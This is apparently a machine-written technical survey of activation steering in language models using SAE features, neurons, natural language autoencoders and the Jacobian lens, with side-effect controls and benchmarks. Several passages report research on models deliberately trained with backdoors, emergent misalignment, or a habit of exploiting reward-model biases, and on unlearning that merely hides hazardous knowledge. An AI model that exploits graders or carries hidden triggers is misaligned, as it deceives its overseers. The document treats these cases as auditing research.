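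Exam scores can also stay steady when steering makes a model's text incoherent. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards various personas. MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. Auto Steer did reduce MMLU accuracy, but its test had the models write out their reasoning first, which gives incoherent text more opportunity to spoil the answer.

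The best support for the type-token ratio comes from Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and three steering methods on four models, each in a base and a chat version. The type-token ratio agreed more closely with a judge model's fluency ratings than perplexity did.

They also checked the judge by rating 1,200 replies themselves without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the judge was 0.78 for whether the concept appeared, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction. None of their methods used an SAE, but the steered text often failed in the same way, by repeating itself. A sensible minimum is to have a judge model rate fluency, use the diversity ratio as a quick second check, and have a person read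 some of the replies.

### One feature against several

Testing features one at a time doesn't show what they will do together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combined Qwen features for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing the philosophy feature alone by 500 left the practical tasks intact. Suppressing all three by 500 produced a recipe headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" with invented codes in place of real details, and an engine explanation that kept repeating "high-pressure".

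They think each feature helps the model fill its sentences with content. If one is missing, the other two can compensate, but if all three are missing, the model produces an empty template.

However, the joint edit is also larger. The cosine similarities between the three directions are −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so the sum of three directions of length 1 has a length of:

√(3 + 2(−0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)) = 1.91

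At a strength of 500, the joint edit therefore adds a vector of length 955, so the fair comparison is with a single feature at about −1,000. At that strength, each of the three features broke the engine explanation on its own, and suppressing the philosophy feature reduced diversity to 0.65 of normal, compared with 0.56 for the joint edit. Placeholder text still seemed more common with the joint edit (7 of 72 replies) than with single features (1 of 90), but the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

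Size explains some of the effect in the other models too. On Llama's practical tasks, the detector flagged 20.8% of replies when three features were at −10 and none when the main feature alone was at −10. When the main feature alone was at −17.9, to match the joint edit's size, the detector flagged 12.5%, and diversity fell as far as it did with the joint edit. The difference was clearer with boosting, where diversity was 0.42 for the joint edit and 0.79 for a single-feature edit of the same size.

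On Gemma, the detector flagged 58.3% of practical replies after three features were boosted by 200 each, and none after one feature was boosted by 200. The three-feature edit had a combined length of about 345. In the single-feature test closest to that length, which used a boost of 400, the detector flagged 38.9%.

Before using several features together, a user should test the full set of edits, then test one of its features alone, scaled to the set's total length. If both do similar damage, lowering the strengths may be enough to fix it. If only the full set does damage, the combination is more likely the cause.

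### Random directions and unrelated features

Large edits can disrupt a model whatever their direction. To measure this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen along 50 random directions at a strength of 1,000, which changed the length and angle of the activations about as much as the joint edit did. They also tried five other groups of three features, each matched to the original group in total length. Those features were active on practical tasks but had no special connection to philosophical replies.

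| Edit to Qwen | Replies with placeholder text | Flagged by the detector | Diversity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy feature, −1,000 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Original three features, −500 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five unrelated groups of three, −500 | 0 of 360 | 8.3–54.2% | 0.30–1.17 |

Placeholder text was about 39 times as common with the original three features as with random directions. The true gap may be larger, because three of the six random cases were ordinary phrases, such as "fiscal year (FY)", that the placeholder detector wrongly flagged. Most of the cases with the three features came from the recipe prompt, so it is fairer to compare recipes alone, where placeholder text appeared in 4 of 12 outputs with the three features and 2 of 400 with random directions.

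But the loop detector flagged the random directions and the unrelated groups more often than the original three features. The Qwen results therefore show that editing these three features causes a particular kind of damage, but not that it causes more damage than other edits of the same size.

On the other models, editing the three features sometimes did more damage than editing along random directions. When Gemma's three features were boosted, the detector flagged 21 of 36 practical replies, compared with 2 of 120 for random directions of matched size. Suppressing them did not clearly differ from the random directions. On Llama, suppressing the three features led the detector to flag 20.8% of replies and reduced diversity to 0.30, compared with no flagged replies and a diversity of 0.90 for random directions.

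An unrelated feature is a stricter control than a random direction, since the model may make little use of a random direction. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini to refuse more requests and found that its scores for factual recall and reasoning fell. The model didn't refuse any benchmark questions, and steering with an unrelated feature lowered the scores by a similar amount, so the losses probably came from steering at that strength rather than from the refusal feature in particular. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also list an unrelated single feature among their controls but report no result for it, so their only evidence of this kind comes from the unrelated groups.

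*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used two further controls for steering vectors made from contrasting examples. One is a vector made from the same examples after shuffling the labels that mark which ones show the behaviour. The other is a vector scaled to shift the model's predictions on off-target text by the same KL divergence as the real one. The real vectors changed behaviour much more than either control did, and much more than random vectors of equal length.

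Shuffling the labels would also be a good check on a contrastive search for SAE features. If the features found with shuffled labels make replies just as formal, the search has probably not found anything specific to formality.

### Unrelated tasks

Anthropic's study of social bias showed early on that a feature can affect subjects its description doesn't mention. The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a benchmark covering nine kinds of social bias, and kept the steering factor between −5 and 5. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature across that range increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The feature was active on *discussions* of gender bias, so someone hoping to reduce bias might well have boosted it.

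Political features had similar off-target effects. An anti-abortion feature increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature for immigrants taking jobs changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that the contexts where a feature is active don't reliably predict its effects.

Some features worked as hoped. Boosting a feature for multiple perspectives reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, without lowering accuracy on BBQ. A neutrality feature also reduced bias but slightly lowered accuracy.

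These off-target effects may partly reflect which opinions tend to appear together in the model's training text. Prompts can produce them too. When Durmus and colleagues told the model to generally favour abortion rights and then asked about immigration, it chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time, compared with 51.5% when they told it to generally oppose abortion rights. The study covered only 29 of the SAE's millions of features, too few to establish how common such effects are.

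Later work suggests that features rarely have a single effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* found that even when a feature's effects have a clear structure, they usually span several directions in the model's output. Boosting the feature can therefore also change the probabilities of related outputs.

Average scores can hide which answers steering changes. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated answers in the fine-tuned ones. The overall scores didn't show this, so it helps to check which answers changed as well as the score.

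Goyal and Daumé divide the side effects to look for into three groups. For an edit that makes prose more formal, the first would include changes in fluency and in unrelated abilities such as arithmetic. The second covers changes in related properties, perhaps politeness or the length of replies. The third is whether those related properties remain intact on different kinds of input, such as prompts in another language. Steering can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, so a user should retest that too.

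Someone also has to decide how much loss is acceptable. Raj sets a limit ε and accepts a strength α only if it meets this condition on three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag):

min L_k(α) ≥ −ε

L_k(α) is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark k. Raj picks the accepted strength with the largest effect on behaviour and repeats the measurements at that strength on new questions. Across four models and seven behaviours, 37.5% of the chosen edits passed this second test with a limit of 1 percentage point, 72.7% with 3 points and 76.8% with 5.

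The low figure for the 1-point limit may partly reflect noise. Suppose an edit changes 6% of a model's answers on 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The edit does no harm on average, but the standard error of the measured change is √(0.06/1,500), or 0.63 points. The lower end of the confidence interval would be about 1.2 points below the measured change. This harmless edit would therefore usually fail, so a strict limit requires a test with many questions.

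Edits that passed could still harm abilities outside the three benchmarks, and their effects on multiple-choice answers didn't always carry over to free writing. A user who wants formal emails should test on emails and on any other tasks the model variant will do.

### Which conclusion each test supports

A user needs at least the first three results below to claim that a feature "makes replies more formal". Someone who plans to deploy the edit also needs the last result, and the fifth if the edit combines several features.

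| Test | Good result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Range of strengths | Formality rises steadily, then levels off | The edit controls formality within that range, on prompts like those tested |
| Text quality | Judge ratings and diversity stay close to normal | The change isn't just repetition or breakdown |
| Unrelated feature of the same size | It doesn't make replies formal | The effect is specific to the chosen feature |
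| Random directions of the same size | They don't make replies formal | The effect depends on the edit's direction as well as its size |
| Single against joint edits of the same size | The set does something that no member does alone | The combination matters, and testing its members separately isn't enough |
| Unrelated tasks | Scores stay within a limit set in advance | Those tasks are safe at that strength, but others may not be |

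## Finding and editing by description without a sparse autoencoder

Using an SAE means training a second network, describing its features and keeping it matched to the model. Several newer methods let a user search and edit a model in words without an SAE. Some return to the model's own neurons, which many researchers had abandoned as too muddled to describe. Others translate whole activations into prose and back, or calculate a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary.

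### Describing every neuron

A neuron in an MLP already resembles an SAE feature, because it detects something and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. In recent models such as Llama 3.1, neuron i has this activation:

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x)

Here x is the residual stream as the MLP receives it, gᵢ and uᵢ are learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate and is close to zero when gᵢ · x is strongly negative. The second factor can have either sign. The neuron adds aᵢvᵢ to the stream, so it pushes the stream along its output vector vᵢ when aᵢ is positive and in the opposite direction when aᵢ is negative. A neuron can therefore need two descriptions, one for each sign. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is most positive on text about the east coast or the eastern Sierra and most negative on text about the Pacific Northwest.

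Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce described the positive and negative activations of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They collected the chat and web excerpts that activated each neuron most, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidate descriptions. A fine-tuned Llama model then predicted the neuron's activations from each candidate, and the researchers kept the candidate with the most accurate predictions. Writing several candidates made a large difference. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

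The chosen descriptions scored 0.61 on average, while descriptions written by people scored 0.55. They cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model. This is far more per unit than the $200 that Paulo and colleagues estimated for describing a million SAE features without scoring the descriptions. Like OpenAI's earlier test, this one used only five random excerpts per neuron, so it would rarely catch a description that was too broad. Choi and colleagues also noticed that some neurons that strongly influenced an output were outside their top activation range at the time, so their descriptions might not apply.

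Transluce built an interface on these descriptions that let users search them by meaning, group similar neurons, and boost or suppress a group at once. For example, users could suppress the neurons associated with an irrelevant cue that was misleading the model.

### Steering with a neuron's output vector

Two years later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested single neurons as steering tools in open-weight models. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons. The evidence for each neuron was the passages that activate it most, its automatic description, and a list of the words its output vector promotes. Shone and Dunlap then steered the model by adding that vector everywhere, bypassing the gate that normally limits it to certain contexts.

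Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors steer about as well as trained methods, without training or labelled examples. Trained methods' scores on AxBench varied greatly, so the comparison is imprecise, but the result is still better than AxBench's results for SAE features would suggest. The most likely explanation is that neurons are selected by their output as well as their inputs, which also improved the results for SAE features. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

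A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows why the output matters. It promotes "John" in prompts about both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The description generated by Transluce's method doesn't mention John, so a search for "John" would miss the neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that the neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it adds −v. A user who found this neuron and increased its activation would push the model away from "John".

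Another way to avoid misleading descriptions is to try every neuron and search the results. *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Pushing neuron 271 in layer 7, for example, made the model claim to be a smallpox virus. Users can search the replies to find neurons by their effect.

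The pushes were large. The first attempt added a vector 1.25 times as long as a typical activation at that layer, whereas the best strength in the Eiffel Tower experiment was about half the typical length. If the reply was incoherent, the project retried with a weaker push, on average more than once per push. About a third of replies to strong pushes changed when the only difference was which other prompts were processed in the same batch, although 536 of 580 clear personas persisted through three such reruns. The library covers a single question, so a user can't look up which neuron makes an email formal.

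### Neurons in fine-tuned models

Neurons have an advantage over SAE features for editing a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights but not its position in the network. Neuron 2760 of layer 28 can therefore be compared directly with its counterpart in the base model, whereas an SAE feature number identifies a feature only within its own SAE.

Shone and Dunlap used this to look for hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Some had backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a trigger is present. Others had emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples in a narrow subject causes misbehaviour in unrelated ones. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, and that comparing neurons helped an auditor find the trained behaviour. If fine-tuning generally reuses these functions,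 a neuron's description should often remain useful afterwards, though a user should still check when the neuron is active in the fine-tuned model.

They also examined public models that had been made to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This fits the PISCES results, where retraining on related text brought back much of a removed concept.

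### Was superposition misread?

The move from neurons to SAEs rested on the idea that models store more concepts than they have neurons. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project that first described neurons automatically, now thinks he and others misread the evidence for this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he returns to InceptionV1, the image model that supplied the classic examples, including a neuron that responded to both cat faces and car fronts. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

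The essay's most direct test varies the size of the network. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Over a 300-fold range of sizes, Cammarata instead found that smaller networks had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network has several for different kinds. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons growing from one meaning into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron directions had one main role, 7% had two related roles and 2–4% remained unexplained. These shares depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored. Cammarata calls the essay's argument a working hypothesis.

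In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) made more systematic measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like Mixtral, is divided into sub-networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those sub-networks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role in the model's computation, or one role that far outweighed the others.

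Research agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. A judge model given only a description could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the team ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with predicted ones, this repaired 73% of the damage that the test could repair. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

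The 95% is less impressive than it looks because random text makes detection easy, as it does for SAE features. The written texts are stronger evidence, because a vague or mistaken description would be a poor guide for writing them. But these tests concern what activates a neuron, not whether boosting it will produce the described behaviour.

Even if each neuron had one clear meaning, that would also not settle the dispute about superposition, which concerns the residual stream as well. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons writing to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. Shone and Dunlap address a narrower point that matters more for steering. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron with several meanings usually expresses one at a time, depending on the context.

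Other researchers still treat it as normal for a neuron to have several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks a neuron's apparent behaviour into small testable conditions, groups them by meaning, and refines a separate description for each group. One neuron's conditions split into a group about causes and another about prepositions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, accepts much of the evidence but notes that nobody outside the large labs knows whether it extends to their undisclosed architectures. The post adds that interpretability was meant to help with new behaviour in unexpected situations, which is a harder test than explaining activations on familiar text.

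SAEs still have an advantage when a concept is spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though those neurons have related meanings. An SAE can represent such a pattern as one feature. It also reads everything in the residual stream, including the output of the attention blocks, which no MLP neuron represents. In Claude 3 Sonnet, most of the sampled features had no close equivalent among the neurons of earlier layers. A user who wants to edit a broad quality may therefore need only one or two SAE features instead of a group of neurons.

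### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in ordinary text, so its user is not limited to the entries in a catalogue of neurons or features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token in its prompt and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor reads z and tries to recover h.

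Untrained copies produce nonsense, since neither has ever done this task. The researchers therefore began by fine-tuning both on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, which let them explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for explanations that the reconstructor could use:

reward = −‖h − R(z)‖²

At each step the reconstructor also learned to bring its output, R(z), closer to h. Training raised the explained variance to 60–80%. The fine-tuning on summaries, together with a KL penalty during reinforcement learning, kept the explanations readable. The researchers added the summaries after some early runs without them degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

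To steer, a user edits the explanation and reconstructs both versions. The difference between the two results gives a direction:

Δ = R(edited z) − R(original z)

h' = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α is the edit's relative strength. This works only if the reconstructor's output depends on what the words mean. It appears to, since paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French reduced the explained variance only slightly.

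Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the explanations indicated that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then steered the model at that token only. The edit worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

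Their second test is more persuasive, because the edited words didn't name the desired output. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at one token of the formula made the model give odd numbers much more often than a random vector did, and the model still always answered with a number.

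Both tests changed one token of one short prompt, and the researchers say they weren't trying to beat existing steering methods. Making a whole reply formal would need a vector that works across many tokens, and averaging the differences from many edited explanations might provide one.

The main weakness of NLAs is that their explanations contain many false claims. Claims about the general theme of a text are more often right than claims about specific details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Longer training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. False claims are a problem for editing because changing one still produces a vector, and the user can't tell from the formula that the original activation never contained the thing they edited.

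NLAs did much better than SAEs in one test, where agents had to discover why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Researchers had trained it to exploit known biases in the models that grade replies. Agents with an NLA could find this cause without seeing the training data, while an SAE didn't reliably help in any setting. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea connecting them. However, the NLA had an advantage because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from copies of the misbehaving model, which already contained information about the biases. The test also didn't cover editing.

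In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) avoids the problem of false claims by training a model to write example texts instead of explanations. The model receives a direction, and its reward increases as its text's activations align more closely with that direction. Anyone can check the text by running it through the original model. The trained model produced activating text for 89% of SAE features it hadn't seen in training, and identified the concepts behind steering vectors about as well as an NLA. It could help check a direction found by any of the methods here.

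### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens starts from a word and calculates a direction for it. Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method measures how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ alters the final residual stream, at the same token and all later ones, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

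J is a square matrix, one per layer. If u is the row of the unembedding matrix for some token, the direction for that token is:

v = Jᵀu

If we ignore the model's final normalisation, adding αv/‖v‖ to the activation raises the token's score by about α‖v‖ on average, and no other edit of the same length raises it more. VocabProj effectively treats J as the identity, which assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. The lens corrects for differences between these coordinates, which makes it more useful in earlier layers.

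The lens also allows an edit that swaps two concepts. The edit measures how much of each word's direction the activation contains, exchanges the two amounts, and leaves everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. Each of the lens's directions belongs to a single token, so many concepts have no direction unless the method is extended. The lens's output is also mostly noise in about the first third of the model, and in the last few layers it shows only the next word.

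In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) tested whether a few concept words are enough to steer a model. The experiment was small, run on a laptop with Qwen3-1.7B and a lens that Neuronpedia had already published. The comparison included a vector that others had derived from a model fine-tuned to answer in capitals. Directions built from concept words worked well for simple behaviours, such as writing in capitals or speaking strangely. For behaviours that a few words can't capture, they were brittle and made the model hallucinate.

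That pattern follows from the formula, because a direction for "formal" makes the model more likely to output the word "formal", not necessarily to write formally. The same problem filled Auto Steer's creative story with the word "creative". Directions for words that formal writers use, such as "regarding" and "hereby", would probably work better, but they might add stock phrases without changing the tone.

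Researchers are still developing the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations, calculate a separate J for each group, and combine them, giving little weight to the groups that produce noise. In preliminary tests, the combined matrix revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the original J, which it can replace directly. However, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not work on GPT-2, an older, smaller model.

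### Letting a model write the edit

A capable language model can also skip the search and build an edit itself. Researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics, mentioning only that repetition might be a problem. Astra read some of the small model's answers, confirmed that it often got stuck in loops, and wrote short examples with and without repetition. Astra used these examples to find a direction for looping, then edited the small model's weights without further training.

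Many readers took this as a new ability to program weights directly. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that it is equivalent to a form of steering:

h' = h + (s · h)d

Here d is the fixed direction, and s sets how strongly to push in each context. Training s improved the results further. Astra's choice of short invented examples also worked considerably better than using Qwen's real answers. The procedure is close to Auto Steer's, but it takes the direction straight from the examples instead of from an SAE. The user still gets a vector with no description, so they have to judge the edit by its effects.

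### Comparison with SAE features

| Unit | Preparation | Requests it can handle | Evidence on steering | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | Train an SAE for each layer, then describe its features | Concepts with a feature of their own | Poor on average, much better after selecting for output | Easy to measure on any text with the same SAE |
| Neuron | No training; about $21,000 to describe an 8B model | Concepts that one neuron or a group of them represents | About level with trained methods | Easy to measure, including in fine-tuned versions |
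| NLA | Train two copies of the model with reinforcement learning | Anything a user can write as an edit to an explanation | About half of the rhyme edits worked | Hard, because explanations contain false claims |
| Jacobian lens direction | Average over 1,000 prompts | Mostly single words | Good for simple styles in one small test | Easy to read as a list of words |

These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which method is most precise. The methods differ more clearly in compute, and the lens needs by far the least to set up. Training an SAE can take hundreds of millions of tokens, although users can download a trained SAE, lens or NLA for many open models. NLAs also take a lot of compute to run, since a full-sized model has to write several paragraphs about a single token for each explanation.

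For a request about a word or a simple style, trying a lens direction first takes little effort. Neurons are a better choice when the model has been fine-tuned and its SAE may no longer fit. An NLA accepts the widest range of requests, but is currently more useful for suggesting what to look for than for making the edit. Public SAEs still offer a large, searchable catalogue of features, and editing one feature can sometimes replace editing many neurons.

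All of these methods end by adding a vector to an activation, so Hewitt's warning that a vector's effect can change completely with its strength applies to neurons, edited explanations and concept words as much as to SAE features. The tests for strength, text quality and side effects apply equally.
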